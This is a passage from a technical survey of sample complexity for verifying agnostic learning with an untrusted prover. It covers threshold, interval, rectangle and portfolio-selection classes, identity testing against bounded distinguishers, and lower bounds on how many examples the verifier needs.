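Goldwasser and colleagues raise two objections to their own comparison. The verifier guarantees only 2·Opt + ε, while the learner in the comparison has to reach Opt + ε. So the saving might come from the weaker guarantee. Alternatively, the verifier might be able to estimate Opt from a small sample without any certificate, in which case the prover would be needed only to find the rule. They answer both objections by proving four bounds for the same class:

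| Task | Examples from D |
|---|---|
| Verify a rule with a prover's help, up to 2·Opt + ε | at most order √d·log d·log(1/δ)/ε⁶ |
| Learn alone, up to Opt + ε | order (d + log 1/δ)/ε² |
| Learn alone, up to 2·Opt + ε, for ε ≤ 1/32 | at least order d/log d |
| Decide alone whether Opt ≤ α or Opt ≥ β, for fixed 0 < α < β < 1/2 | at least order d/log d |

The third bound rules out the first objection, since a learner with the same slack still needs nearly d examples. The fourth bound rules out the second objection, since for large d, a verifier with about √d examples can't even tell a small Opt from a large one without the certificate.

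The objection about estimating Opt alone is serious, because for some other classes it would succeed. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, studied how well a linear function of d features can predict a numerical label. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, order √d examples are enough to estimate how much of the label's variance the best linear function explains, although finding that function takes order d. As in the birthday problem, the information comes from pairs of examples. Kong and Valiant propose a "verify then buy" arrangement, in which the owner of a dataset hands over a sample that is too small to learn from but large enough to show what the data is worth. Without assumptions about the correlations between features or the size of the coefficients, however, order d examples are necessary even to tell a perfect linear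 relationship from pure noise.

Similarly, the buyer in the spam example could have exposed that particular lie without a certificate. Among 30,000 emails, about 450 pairs go to the same user. About half of these pairs have different labels if the labels are coin tosses, and none do if each user's labels are all the same. To prove the fourth bound, Goldwasser and colleagues need distributions for which such shortcuts fail, and they get them from a problem about counting.

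### The reduction from support size

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. Suppose p is an unknown distribution over d outcomes, and every outcome in its support has probability at least 1/d. (Without this minimum, the support could include many outcomes too rare to show up in a sample.) Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved in 2010 that deciding whether the support is smaller than one fixed fraction of d or larger than another takes at least order d/log d samples.

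Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a problem about thresholds. In each interval i they place two points: one on the left with the label 1 and probability p(i)/2, and one on the right with the label 0 and probability 1/(2d). An increasing threshold can't get both right, so the best rule errs on the less likely one. If outcome i is outside the support, the left point never occurs and the loss in that interval is 0. If i is in the support, then p(i) is at least 1/d, so the right point is no more likely than the left and the loss is 1/(2d). Adding up the intervals gives

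Opt = (size of the support) / (2d).

For example, if p assigns the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0 to four outcomes, Opt is 3/8.

Anyone with samples from p can produce examples from this threshold problem by tossing a coin for each example. On heads, they draw an outcome i from p and output the left point of interval i. On tails, they pick an interval at random and output its right point. Each example uses at most one sample from p. An algorithm that could estimate Opt from far fewer than d/log d examples would therefore estimate support size from equally few samples, which contradicts the Valiants' bound.

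The bound for learning with slack follows. Suppose a learner could reach loss 2·Opt + ε with few examples, for ε = 1/32. We could run it and then measure the loss of its rule to within 1/32, using only a constant number of further examples. If Opt is at most 1/8, the measured loss will be at most 2/8 + 2/32 = 5/16. If Opt is at least 3/8, the measured loss will be at least 3/8 − 1/32 = 11/32, which is more than 5/16. So the learner would let us tell a small Opt from a large one with fewer examples than that task requires.

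This step needs a proper learner, because an improper one could label every left point 1 and every right point 0 and make no mistakes on these distributions. The factor of 2 doesn't help improper learners in general either, because when Opt = 0, 2·Opt is also 0, and any learner, proper or improper, needs order d/ε examples. The reduction also shows that the difficulty remains for proper learners when Opt is well above 0.

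In these distributions the label of every point is known in advance, and only the probabilities of the inputs are unknown. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) finds the same source of difficulty in related classes. It studies property testing, where an algorithm must tell Opt = 0 from a large Opt without a prover. For unions of k intervals, order √k examples are enough if the distribution of inputs is known, but at least order k/log k are needed if it isn't. The proof also reduces from support size and covers several other standard classes, such as halfspaces (rules that split the space with a flat boundary).

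Support size is hard to estimate because distributions with different support sizes can produce matching pairs equally often. Suppose there are 600 possible outcomes. In one distribution, 300 outcomes have probability 1/300 each. In another, 300 outcomes have probability 1/600 each and another 100 have probability 1/200 each. In the threshold problem, Opt is 1/4 for the first and 1/3 for the second. Two samples match with probability 1/300 under both, so counting matching pairs doesn't help distinguish them if one doesn't know which outcomes are the common ones. Matching triples are 25% more frequent under the second distribution, but observing them requires a larger sample.

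Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, extend this idea by constructing pairs of distributions that have supports of different sizes but agree on all groups of up to about log d matching samples, not just on pairs. They also give an estimator that finds the support size to within εd outcomes using order (d/log d)·log²(1/ε) samples, and prove that this is optimal. A reduction from support size therefore can't raise the lower bound from d/log d to d.

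A prover makes the problem easier because it has to say *which* outcomes occur. Suppose that the true distribution has 300 outcomes and a dishonest seller claims that it has 400, to make Opt look higher. The seller's description must then assign a probability of at least 1/600 to each of at least 100 outcomes that never occur. The description is therefore at a distance of at least 1/6 from the truth, which an identity tester can detect with order √d samples. Herman and Rothblum (2022) studied this kind of help for properties of distributions in general in *Verifying The Unseen*. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), their protocol verifies a claimed support size for a distribution over N outcomes with two messages and about √N samples, provided that the verifier can keep its coin tosses secret.

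## Verifying through a summary of the data: intervals and rectangles

Mutreja and Shafer remove the factor of 2 from the threshold protocol's guarantee by having the prover send more information. It sends a coarse summary of the data, from which the verifier can calculate the loss of every rule in the class to within ε/2.

The class consists of all unions of at most d intervals between 0 and 1. For example, a rule in this class might flag a patient whose hormone level lies in any of d ranges. The class has VC dimension 2d, so learning it takes on the order of d/ε² examples. Up to a change of scale, it includes the combined thresholds of 𝒯_d, because each threshold assigns the label 1 to a single interval, from its cut-off to the end of its unit interval.

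### The interval protocol

The protocol has four steps, and only the prover sends anything.

1. The prover draws its examples and cuts the line into k = 12d/ε pieces that each contain the same number of them. For each piece, it works out what fraction of the whole sample lies there with label 0, and what fraction lies there with label 1. It sends the verifier the cut points and these 2k fractions.
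2. The verifier checks that the two fractions for each piece add up to 1/k, and rejects if they don't.
3. The verifier sorts its own examples into 2k regions, one for each combination of a piece and a label. It runs an identity tester to compare them with the prover's fractions, and rejects if the tester does. The tester has to catch any summary at a total variation distance of more than ε/6 from the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ/2.
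4. The verifier finds the union of d intervals that has the lowest loss according to the summary, and outputs it.

In the last step, the verifier treats each piece as a single point, so a rule gives the whole piece one label. The rule's loss on the summary is the total weight of the labels it gets wrong. The verifier can find the best rule by dynamic programming, in time polynomial in k. It goes through the pieces from left to right. For each number of intervals used so far, it records the lowest loss reached by any rule that labels the current piece 0, and does the same for rules that label it 1.

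The prover supplies only information about the data, and the verifier runs the optimization that picks the rule. The protocol is therefore proper, whatever the prover sends.

Without the check in step 2, a dishonest prover could mislead the verifier with an accurate summary. Suppose that x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, that every x below 1/2 has the label 1, and that every other x has the label 0. The interval from 0 to 1/2 has a loss of 0, so Opt = 0. The prover could send one piece that covers almost the whole line and report that half of it has the label 1 and half the label 0. An identity tester would not reject this summary, because it is correct, but it omits where the labels change. Under the summary, every rule has a loss of about 1/2. The check forces the prover to claim a weight of 1/k for each piece, and the tester can detect if this claim is false for pieces that matter.

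### Why a false summary fails

Mutreja and Shafer's proof of soundness considers two cases, depending on how far the summary is from the true weights of the 2k regions.

If the distance is more than ε/6, the identity tester rejects with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

If the distance is at most ε/6, the verifier may accept a summary that is partly false. This does little harm because the summary still provably gives the loss of every rule in the class to within ε/2.

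The weights may be wrong, but this contributes at most ε/6 to the error. Once the data has been cut into regions, the points a rule gets wrong form an event, and total variation distance limits the error in the probability of any event.

The summary is also coarse. It doesn't show where in a piece the labels lie, and a rule may label part of a piece 1 and the rest 0. But this can happen only in a piece that contains an endpoint of one of the rule's intervals. Everywhere else the rule gives the whole piece one label, so treating the piece as a point changes nothing. A union of d intervals has at most 2d endpoints. The summary assigns a weight of 1/k to each piece, so it assigns the affected pieces a total weight of at most

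2d/k = 2d · ε/(12d) = ε/6.

Their true weight can be higher by the distance between the summary and the truth, which is at most another ε/6. Coarseness therefore contributes at most ε/3, and the two sources together contribute at most ε/2.

For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, there are 1.2 million pieces. Any one rule changes its label inside at most 20,000 of them, or one in sixty. The summary doesn't need to show what happens inside those pieces, and the verifier doesn't need to know in advance which ones they are.

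As with uniform convergence, the rule with the lowest loss on the summary is therefore ε-good. Whatever the prover does, the probability that the verifier outputs a rule that isn't ε-good is at most δ/2.

The protocol as described assumes that no single value of x has positive probability. If 5% of patients have a reading of exactly zero, for instance, the prover might be unable to cut the line into equal pieces. Mutreja and Shafer separately list the heavy values, meaning those with probability above ε/d. There are at most about d/ε of them, so the list doesn't make the summary much longer. A heavy value also causes no error from coarseness, since a rule gives every example with that value the same label.

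### What the verifier and the prover pay

The identity tester needs order √N/ε² examples for N outcomes, and here N = 2k = 24d/ε. The verifier's sample is therefore of order

m_V = √d · log(1/δ) / ε^2.5,

and the honest prover's is of order

m_P = d²/ε⁴ + d · log(1/δ)/ε³.

With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and the dependence on δ, the verifier needs about 31,600 examples, a learner needs 1,000,000, and the honest prover needs a trillion. By the same estimate, the verifier needs fewer examples than a learner once d exceeds 1/ε, which is 10 here, whereas in the threshold protocol d must exceed ten billion.

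Ignoring constants, however, overstates the protocol's advantage. The 24d/ε regions and the distance of ε/6 multiply the verifier's figure by about 176. A learner that relies on uniform convergence has to handle a VC dimension of 2d and measure losses to within ε/2, which multiplies its figure by only 8. With d = 10,000 and no other constants, the verifier would need about 5.6 million examples and the learner 8 million. The advantage grows with √d, so at d = 1,000,000 they would need 56 million and 800 million. A more careful proof could probably reduce the 176, but the current protocol is unlikely to give a thirtyfold saving at d = 10,000.

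The trillion examples are a bigger obstacle. An honest prover needs a million times as much data as a learner because, as with thresholds, the identity tester has a narrow tolerance of about ε/√N, or 0.0003 in the example. Learning the weights of N = 100,000 regions that precisely takes on the order of N/0.0003², or about 10¹², examples.

(The prover chooses the cut points after looking at its sample, so its frequencies have to be accurate for every possible way of cutting the line. Uniform convergence takes care of this. For each label, any selection from the k pieces forms at most k/2 separate intervals, so the events in question have a VC dimension of only 2k.)

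A learner's million examples would make a poor summary. Spread over 100,000 regions, they average about ten per region, and a count that averages ten is typically off by around 30%. The whole table of counts would be roughly 0.13 from the truth, which is more than ε, so an honest prover that sent it would risk rejection. The same examples are still enough to find an ε-good rule, because the table's errors mostly cancel over the long runs of regions that a union of 10,000 intervals can select.

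Mutreja and Shafer note that the tester's tolerance affects only the prover's sample and not the verifier's. The prover's bill has already come down a little: Mutreja and Shafer's conference version of 2023 has an extra factor of log(d/ε) in it. A better tester would reduce it much further. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, determined up to a logarithmic factor what tolerance costs. A tester that accepts any error up to ε₁ and rejects any error above ε₂ needs at most order

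√N/ε₂² + N · max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²)

samples. As long as the second term is no larger than the first, tolerance is free. This allows ε₁ to be as large as 1/√N, provided that ε₂ is at least N^(−1/4), whereas the usual analysis allows only ε₂/√N.

In the interval protocol, this would reduce the honest prover's sample from order d²/ε⁴ to order d²/ε², or from 10¹² to 10¹⁰ in the example, without increasing the verifier's sample. The verifier could also tolerate larger errors by collecting more data. If it accepted errors up to 0.01, it would need about 130,000 examples instead of 31,600, and the prover would need 10⁹. But the verifier's sample grows quickly after that, and to accept a summary based on a learner's sample, it would have to collect about as much data as a learner.

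### Matching the data only as far as the class can tell

The learner's table is far from the true distribution in total variation distance, but no union of d intervals distinguishes the two. In July 2026, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto turned this observation into a general method in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*. Their verifier tests the prover's description only on events that rules in the class can express.

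They measure error by *fooling distance*. For a class F of yes-or-no rules, the fooling distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the event f(x) = 1, over all f in F:

dist_F(P, Q) = max over f in F of |P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)|.

For some infinite classes, the definition needs a least upper bound instead of a maximum. The name "fooling distance" comes from pseudorandomness, where a distribution fools a class of tests if no test in the class can distinguish it from the distribution it imitates. If F contains every possible rule, fooling distance is the same as total variation distance.

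The total variation distance can be much larger than the fooling distance. For example, let P be uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and let Q be uniform on the even ones. The total variation distance is 1/2, because Q gives the odd numbers probability zero. In any single interval, the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one, so the interval's probabilities under P and Q differ by at most 1/1,000. A union of k intervals can contain k even numbers and no odd ones, which makes the difference k/1,000. The fooling distance reaches 1/2 only when k is 500.

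The verifier needs to assess losses, which depend on the label as well as on x. For each rule f in the class F, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* therefore defines an *error indicator*, which is 1 for an example (x, y) if f(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. The probability that it equals 1 is the loss of f. So if F̃ is the class of all these error indicators, the fooling distance for F̃ between a claimed distribution D′ and the real D is the largest difference between any rule's loss under D′ and its loss under D, over all rules in F.

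This gives a short protocol for any class. The prover sends a complete description D′ of the distribution and a rule f′. The verifier uses the description alone to check whether f′ has the lowest loss under D′, and rejects if it doesn't. Then it runs an identity tester for F̃ on its own examples. The tester must accept if D′ = D, and reject if the fooling distance is more than ε/2. If the tester accepts, the verifier outputs f′.

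An honest prover sends D itself, so the verifier accepts with high probability. If a dishonest prover's description passes the test, then with high probability it gives every loss to within ε/2, so f′ is ε-good for the same reason as in the interval protocol.

However, the interval protocol requires the weights of all 2k regions to be correct in total variation distance. This stronger condition implies that the losses are correct, but it takes more data to test.

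### Reducing labelled data to inputs

Researchers had designed identity testers for classes of events about x, such as unions of intervals, but not for error indicators. The lifting lemma in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* shows how to use a tester for F to test against F̃.

Testing the inputs alone is not enough, because the prover may describe them correctly and lie about the labels. Suppose again that x is uniform and that the label is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above. If the prover claims that x is uniform and the labels are coin tosses, both the inputs and the overall share of 1-labels match the claim.

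The verifier can expose the lie by mixing real data with claimed data. It forms two artificial distributions over inputs:

- M₁ combines the *real* inputs that have the label 1 with the *claimed* inputs that have the label 0.
- M₀ combines the *real* inputs that have the label 0 with the *claimed* inputs that have the label 1.

In both cases, it mixes the two labels in the proportions that the prover claims. If the description is correct, M₁ and M₀ both equal the claimed distribution of inputs. In the example, both differ from it. Half of M₁ comes from the real 1-labelled inputs, which all lie below 1/2, and half from the claimed 0-labelled inputs, which are spread evenly. So M₁ puts a probability of 3/4 on the left half of the line, instead of the claimed 1/2. By the same reasoning, M₀ puts only 1/4 there. A tester for single intervals can detect either difference.

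The lemma bounds the fooling distance for F̃ by the sum of three terms: twice the error in the claimed share of 1-labels, the fooling distance for F between M₁ and the claimed inputs, and the same distance for M₀. The proof treats a rule's two kinds of mistake separately. Correcting the share of 1-labels changes any loss by at most the first term. Replacing the claimed 1-labelled inputs with real ones then changes how often the rule wrongly answers 0. The overall probability that the rule answers 1 changes by the same amount, so the second term bounds this change. In the same way, the third term bounds the change in how often the rule wrongly answers 1 when real 0-labelled inputs replace the claimed ones. In the example, the first term is zero and the other two are 1/4 each. They add up to 1/2, which is exactly the gap between the true loss of 0 and the claimed loss of 1/2 for the interval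 from 0 to 1/2.

The verifier needs no new source of data to draw from M₁. It picks a label at random in the claimed proportions. If the label is 0, it generates an input from the prover's description, and if the label is 1, it uses the next 1-labelled example from its own sample. The test on M₁ uses only 1-labelled examples from the sample and the test on M₀ only 0-labelled ones, so both tests can use the same sample. If one label is so rare that the verifier runs out of examples, it abandons that test without rejecting. The proof shows that this is unlikely in a test that should reject.

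In total, if a tester for F needs m examples for any written description, the verifier needs 2m plus order log(1/δ)/ε², and ε and δ get worse only by constant factors. Finding a protocol for a new class therefore comes down to finding an identity tester for it. Such a tester always exists, because with order d/ε² examples it can simply estimate the probability of every event in a class of VC dimension d. But this is what learning costs, so the method saves data only for classes with a better tester. (The reduction also works in the other direction to some extent, which is useful for proving lower bounds.)

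### A better bound for intervals

For unions of k intervals, a better tester has existed since 2014. Diakonikolas, Kane and Nikishkin (2014), in *Testing Identity of Structured Distributions*, showed that order √k/ε² samples are enough to tell whether a distribution matches a written description, as far as k intervals can tell. Combined with the lifting lemma, their tester gives a verifier that needs order

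√k · log(1/δ) / ε²

examples. For k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000, compared with 31,600 for the earlier protocol, with constants ignored in both. This is also the best possible order of growth in both k and ε, by a lower bound that Mutreja and Shafer had already proved.

The improvement comes from using several partitions of the line instead of one. Mutreja and Shafer need 12d/ε pieces so that the endpoints can't matter, and the extra factor of 1/ε in the number of pieces becomes a factor of 1/√ε in the sample size. The 2014 tester fixes several partitions into intervals before it sees any data, and runs a collision-type test on each. A coarse partition is enough to detect differences between the data and the description that are spread over wide stretches of the line. Only a fine partition will detect differences in narrow stretches, but the same total difference is then concentrated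 in a small share of the pieces, where it produces many surplus matches, so the test needs no more samples despite the larger number of pieces.

### Rectangles

For n features, the counterpart of an interval is an axis-aligned rectangle, which specifies a range for each feature, such as an age between 50 and 70 and a blood pressure between 140 and 160. A decision tree that compares one feature with a threshold at each step, such as whether age is below 50, divides the space into disjoint rectangles, one for each leaf, where the tree outputs 0 or 1. If at most k leaves are labeled 1, the inputs that the tree maps to 1 form a union of at most k disjoint rectangles. Learning the class of such unions takes on the order of kn/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

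*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* gives the first verification protocol for it. The verifier needs order

k^(6/7) · logⁿ(k)

examples, multiplied by a power of 1/ε that depends on n. For any fixed n and ε, this is less than learning needs once k is large enough.

The tester behind this bound comes from *Testing Closeness of Multivariate Distributions via Ramsey Theory* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Liu, 2023). It compares two unknown distributions using samples from both. The verifier can use this tester because it can generate its own samples from the prover's description.

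Nobody knows in advance which rectangles will reveal a difference, and in several dimensions there is no small set of candidates to try, so the tester uses the samples to choose them. Suppose that two distributions differ on k rectangles, each with a probability of about 1/k and a difference of about ε/k. Among m samples, about m²/k of these rectangles will contain two sample points. The tester takes each such pair as opposite corners of a new, smaller rectangle. A theorem of de Bruijn in Ramsey theory (the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough collection) states that among sufficiently many points, one always lies inside the rectangle that two others span. This helps to show that the smaller rectangle often captures a fair part of the difference.

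The exponent 6/7 comes from balancing two sample requirements. With ε held constant and ignoring logarithmic factors, the small rectangles give about N = m²/k outcomes with a total difference of about η = m²/k². Comparing two unknown distributions when the difference has this form takes about N^(2/3)/η^(4/3) samples, or k²/m^(4/3). Setting this equal to m gives m = k^(6/7).

If we ignore ε and all constants, verifying takes less data than learning when k^(6/7)·logⁿ(k) is smaller than k, which means k^(1/7) must be larger than logⁿ(k). For n = 2 and natural logarithms, that happens only once k reaches about 10²⁵. The crossover may be even higher, because the formal theorem in Diakonikolas and colleagues' paper on rectangles has log^(3n)(k) where the abstract has logⁿ(k), and the larger power moves the crossover to about 10⁹⁹. The dependence on ε is worse still, since the exponent of 1/ε in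 the theorem is of order n²·2^(2^(n+1)), an expression that is already 1,024 for n = 2. The result proves that a gap between verifying and learning exists for rectangles, but no buyer could use it in practice.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that order k^(6/7) samples are necessary to compare two *unknown* distributions, even in two dimensions. A verifier's task is easier because it has a written description of one of them. In one dimension, the exponent is 4/5 when both distributions are unknown and 1/2 when one has a written description. The lower bound that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite for testing uniformity against rectangles grows only as √k times a power of log k, so it does not rule out a much better protocol than the present one.

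The new protocols for intervals and rectangles assume that the honest prover starts with a complete description of D. A prover with only examples would send a description that is slightly wrong, and the testers guarantee acceptance only if it is exactly right. Fooling distance relaxes only the condition for rejecting. The general protocol also lets the verifier search through every rule in the class, however long that takes, to check that f′ is the best one under D′. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* points out that many natural distributions have short descriptions and that a prover would only need to send a description that is close to D in fooling distance, but it doesn't work out how many examples the prover would need. Of the two interval protocols, only the one in which the verifier uses √d/ε^2.5 examples is proven to be doubly efficient.

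## Lower bounds on the verifier's samples

For unions of k intervals, the best protocol needs order √k/ε² examples. Mutreja and Shafer proved that a verifier that must work for every distribution needs at least order √d/ε² examples, whatever the class, so no cleverer protocol or more convenient class can reduce the number to something like log d. Learning takes order d/ε² examples, so a prover can reduce the amount of data by at most a factor of order √d. For d = 1,000,000, that is a factor of about a thousand, ignoring constants.

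### Telling noise from a slight bias

The proof takes d points that the class shatters and draws x uniformly from them. It then compares two kinds of population with this input distribution.

- In a *noise* population, every label is a new toss of a fair coin, so every rule has a loss of exactly 1/2.
- In a *biased* population, each point has a secret preferred label, and an example at that point has this label with probability 1/2 + 4ε. The class shatters the points, so it contains a rule that predicts the preferred label everywhere, and Opt is 1/2 − 4ε.

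(A probability can't exceed 1, so the construction works only for ε up to 1/8.)

To catch a seller who hides the good rule and claims that the labels are pure noise, the buyer must be able to tell a biased population from noise.

Suppose a fair coin toss determines the preferred label at each point. The first example at any point is then equally likely to be labeled 0 or 1 in both kinds of population, so the buyer can learn only from points that come up more than once. Let d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, so that the preferred label has probability 0.54. Two examples at the same point have the same label with probability 0.54² + 0.46² = 0.5032, compared with 0.5 for noise. A sample of 50,000 has about 1,250 pairs of examples at the same point. On average, 625 of these pairs agree under noise and 629 under bias, but the standard deviation is about 18, so the difference is too small to detect. With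 500,000 examples, there are about 125,000 pairs. The difference grows to 400 and the standard deviation to 177, so a test that counts agreements will usually be right.

Counting agreements is only one possible test, but a theorem that Paninski published in 2008 shows that no other test does much better. It bounds the total variation distance between a whole sample of t examples from the noise population and a whole sample of t examples from a randomly chosen biased one. The distance is at most

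½ · √(exp(t² · (8ε)⁴ / d) − 1).

This stays small until t is of order √d/ε². For the 50,000 examples above, it is 0.16, so no test can identify the kind of population correctly more than about 58% of the time.

### Turning a verifier into a test

Mutreja and Shafer show that a verifier that used too few examples could be turned into a test that needs fewer examples than Paninski's lower bound allows. The test receives examples from an unknown population, which is either noise or biased, and has four steps.

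1. It runs the verifier on examples from the unknown population.
2. It simulates the honest prover on made-up examples whose labels are coin tosses.
3. If the verifier outputs a rule, the test measures the loss of that rule on fewer than 3/ε² further examples from the unknown population.
4. It answers "biased" if the verifier rejected or the measured loss is at most 1/2 − 2ε. Otherwise it answers "noise".

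If the population is noise, the simulated prover is an honest prover with the right kind of data. By completeness with δ = 1/3, the verifier outputs a rule with probability at least 2/3. That rule's loss is 1/2, so the test answers "noise" unless the measured loss is far from 1/2.

If the population is biased, the simulated prover acts as a dishonest prover who claims that the labels are noise. By soundness, with probability at least 2/3 the verifier either rejects or outputs a rule with loss at most Opt + ε = 1/2 − 3ε. The measurement will usually confirm such a low loss, and the test outputs "biased".

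The measurement misleads the test with probability at most 1/12. The test is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 1/3 − 1/12 = 7/12 for either kind of population, and Paninski's bound says how many examples that takes. Subtracting the examples used in step 3 gives

m_V ≥ (0.005·√d − 3) / ε².

The right-hand side is positive only when √d exceeds 600, that is, when d exceeds 360,000. For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the verifier needs at least 20,000 examples, whereas √d/ε² is ten million. The theorem therefore describes how the required number of examples grows, but it gives no useful bound for a class of VC dimension 10,000. An earlier version of the paper had a simpler proof, using only the birthday problem, which gave a lower bound of order √d with no dependence on ε.

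### Why a stronger prover doesn't help

Paninski's bound limits the number of examples but not computing time, so the test can simulate a prover with unlimited computing power. It can also simulate a prover who knows the whole distribution, because the simulated prover needs to know only the noise population, which the test has a complete description of. Extra rounds of messages make no difference, since the test simulates both the prover and the verifier.

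The same bound holds for an improper verifier, because under noise every function has a loss of 1/2, whether or not it belongs to the class, and step 3 applies to any rule that the verifier outputs.

The argument does rely on noisy labels, and some protocols escape the bound when each input has a single correct label.

The bound also limits protocols based on *statistical queries*, which are requests for the fraction of the population that has some yes-or-no property. A verifier can check the answers to k such queries with a number of examples that grows only with log k. If k were small enough, the verifier would need fewer than √d examples, which the bound rules out. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* concludes that verifying agnostic learning through public queries takes at least 2^(c√d) queries, for some constant c > 0.

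### Stocking half of the products

For many classes, the verifier might need more than √d samples. The VC dimension alone doesn't determine whether it does, as two versions of the same problem show.

The easier version is an example from Mutreja and Shafer about choosing a portfolio. An agent selects n out of 2n items. One item then comes up at random, from a distribution the agent doesn't know, and the agent loses if it didn't select that item. For instance, a shop might have room for only half of the 1,000,000 products its customers ask for. Its loss is the probability that the next customer wants something it doesn't stock.

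This is a classification problem in which every correct label is 1. Each selection corresponds to a rule that labels the stocked products 1 and the others 0, so the rule errs exactly when a customer asks for a product that isn't stocked. The class of all such rules has VC dimension n, or 500,000 for the shop. It shatters any set of n products, because the shop can stock any subset of them and fill the remaining space with products outside the set.

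Estimating the loss of every selection to within ε takes on the order of n/ε² examples. With a prover, on the order of √n/ε² are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The prover sends a list of the probabilities of all 2n items, and the verifier checks the list with an identity tester and selects the n items with the highest listed probabilities. For the shop with ε = 0.1, this reduces the number of observed customers from 50 million to about 71,000, ignoring constants.

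The verifier also needs on the order of √n examples, because with fewer it couldn't distinguish uniform demand for all the products from uniform demand for an unknown half of them.

### A class for which a prover hardly helps

Goldwasser and colleagues had already studied a version in which the verifier may choose only from a limited list of selections. They take N = 2d² points and choose a random list of rules, each of which labels exactly half of the points 1. The list contains N^(3√N) rules, up to a constant factor. For a million products, it permits about 10^18,000 of the roughly 10^301,000 possible selections.

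The VC dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the list's size, which is of order d·log d, so the class is learnable with that many examples for a fixed ε. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every proper verifier needs at least order d examples, for any fixed ε and δ below 1/8 and all large enough d. A prover can therefore reduce the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor, whatever kind of data it has.

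For the shop, the restriction lowers the VC dimension from 500,000 to at most about 60,000, so learning takes fewer examples. It does not reduce the number needed for verification in the same way, because the verifier still needs order √N examples to see any product twice. Ignoring constants and the dependence on ε, learning takes 500 times as many examples as verification when the shop may stock any half of a million products, and at most 60 times as many when it must choose from the list. For a trillion products, the ratios are 500,000 and at most 120.

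The proof compares two situations. In the first, demand is uniform over all N products. Every permitted selection loses half of the customers, so all of them are optimal, and an honest prover can get the verifier to output one. In the second, demand is uniform over the products in one permitted selection f. Stocking f loses no customers, so Opt is 0, and the verifier must either reject or output a selection that loses less than a fraction ε of the customers.

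In the second situation, a dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if demand were uniform. A verifier with too few examples to see a repeat can't tell the difference, so it outputs some selection h. The sample alone can't ensure that h is close to f, because many permitted selections contain every product in the sample.

Let f₁ and f₂ be two selections from the list. If h loses at most a fraction ε of the customers whether demand follows f₁ or f₂, it is missing at most εN/2 of the products in each. Since h has room for only N/2 products, f₁ and f₂ must share at least N/2 − εN products, which is more than 3N/8 when ε is below 1/8. Two random halves typically share only about N/4 products, and Goldwasser and colleagues choose the list so that no two selections share more than 3N/8. So h must fail for f₁ or for f₂, and the verifier can't determine which.

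To turn this into a statement about probabilities, the proof draws f₁ at random from the list, draws the sample from f₁, and then draws f₂ at random from the permitted selections that contain the sample. The pairs (f₁, sample) and (f₂, sample) have the same distribution, so the verifier's guarantee must hold for both selections. This works only if f₂ usually differs from f₁, so the list must be long enough that every set of up to √N products lies inside at least 1/δ permitted selections. The proof shows that a random list has all the required properties with high probability once d is large enough, but it doesn't give an explicit list.

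The constants are again weak. For δ = 0.1, the proof gives a lower bound of about 0.14·d examples. For a million products, d is about 707, so the verifier would need at least 100 examples, provided d is large enough for the proof to apply.

However, the lower bound's order of growth in d can't be improved. There are 2N = 4d² possible examples, counting both labels, so an identity tester can check a complete description of the distribution with order √(4d²)/ε² = 2d/ε² examples. For a fixed ε, this crude method uses as few examples as any proper protocol for the class, up to a constant factor.

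### What an improper verifier could do

An improper verifier could avoid the difficulty by outputting the rule "always 1", which makes no mistakes when all labels are 1. That rule isn't in the class, because it amounts to stocking every product. The restriction to proper verifiers matters here because the shop can't use a selection that doesn't fit in it.

For a buyer who only wants accurate predictions, the restriction is harder to justify. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that when each input has one correct label, the prover can send the labelling function itself. The verifier then needs only on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples to check that its loss is close to zero, regardless of the VC dimension. In practice, the prover would have to find this function and describe it briefly, and the verifier would have to be able to compute it.

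With noisy labels, no function has zero loss, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how many samples an improper verifier needs. The √d/ε² bound still applies, but their hard examples all have the label 1, so those examples can't be used to show that an improper verifier ever needs close to d samples.

### Why VC dimension isn't enough

The VC dimension alone determines the cost of learning, up to constants. Proper verification has no such rule:

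| Class | VC dimension | Examples needed for proper verification, with ε fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unions of d intervals | 2d | order √d |
| All selections of d out of 2d items | d | order √d |
| The random list of halves of 2d² points | at most order d·log d | order d |

In the last two rows, the number of samples the verifier needs is about the square root of the number of points. The number of points can't determine the sample count in general either, because intervals are defined on a line with infinitely many points. The interval protocols can replace the line with a moderately fine partition, but the random list can't be simplified this way.

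The result for the random list also limits the method based on fooling distance, because that method would turn an identity tester that uses few samples, and only has to consider events the class can express, into a proper protocol whose verifier uses few samples. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* therefore concludes that for some classes whose VC dimension is d up to logarithmic factors, every identity tester that works for all descriptions needs order d samples. Up to those factors, such a tester needs at least as many samples as learning does, even though it may ignore events the class cannot express.

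### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. A class may shatter a million points, but this hardly matters if only five different inputs ever occur. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class can fit pure noise on inputs drawn from a particular distribution P.

To define it, write the two labels as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Draw m inputs x₁, …, x_m from P and toss a fair coin for each one to get a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of the class F is the expected value

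R_m(F, P) = E[ max over f in F of |(1/m) · Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ)| ].

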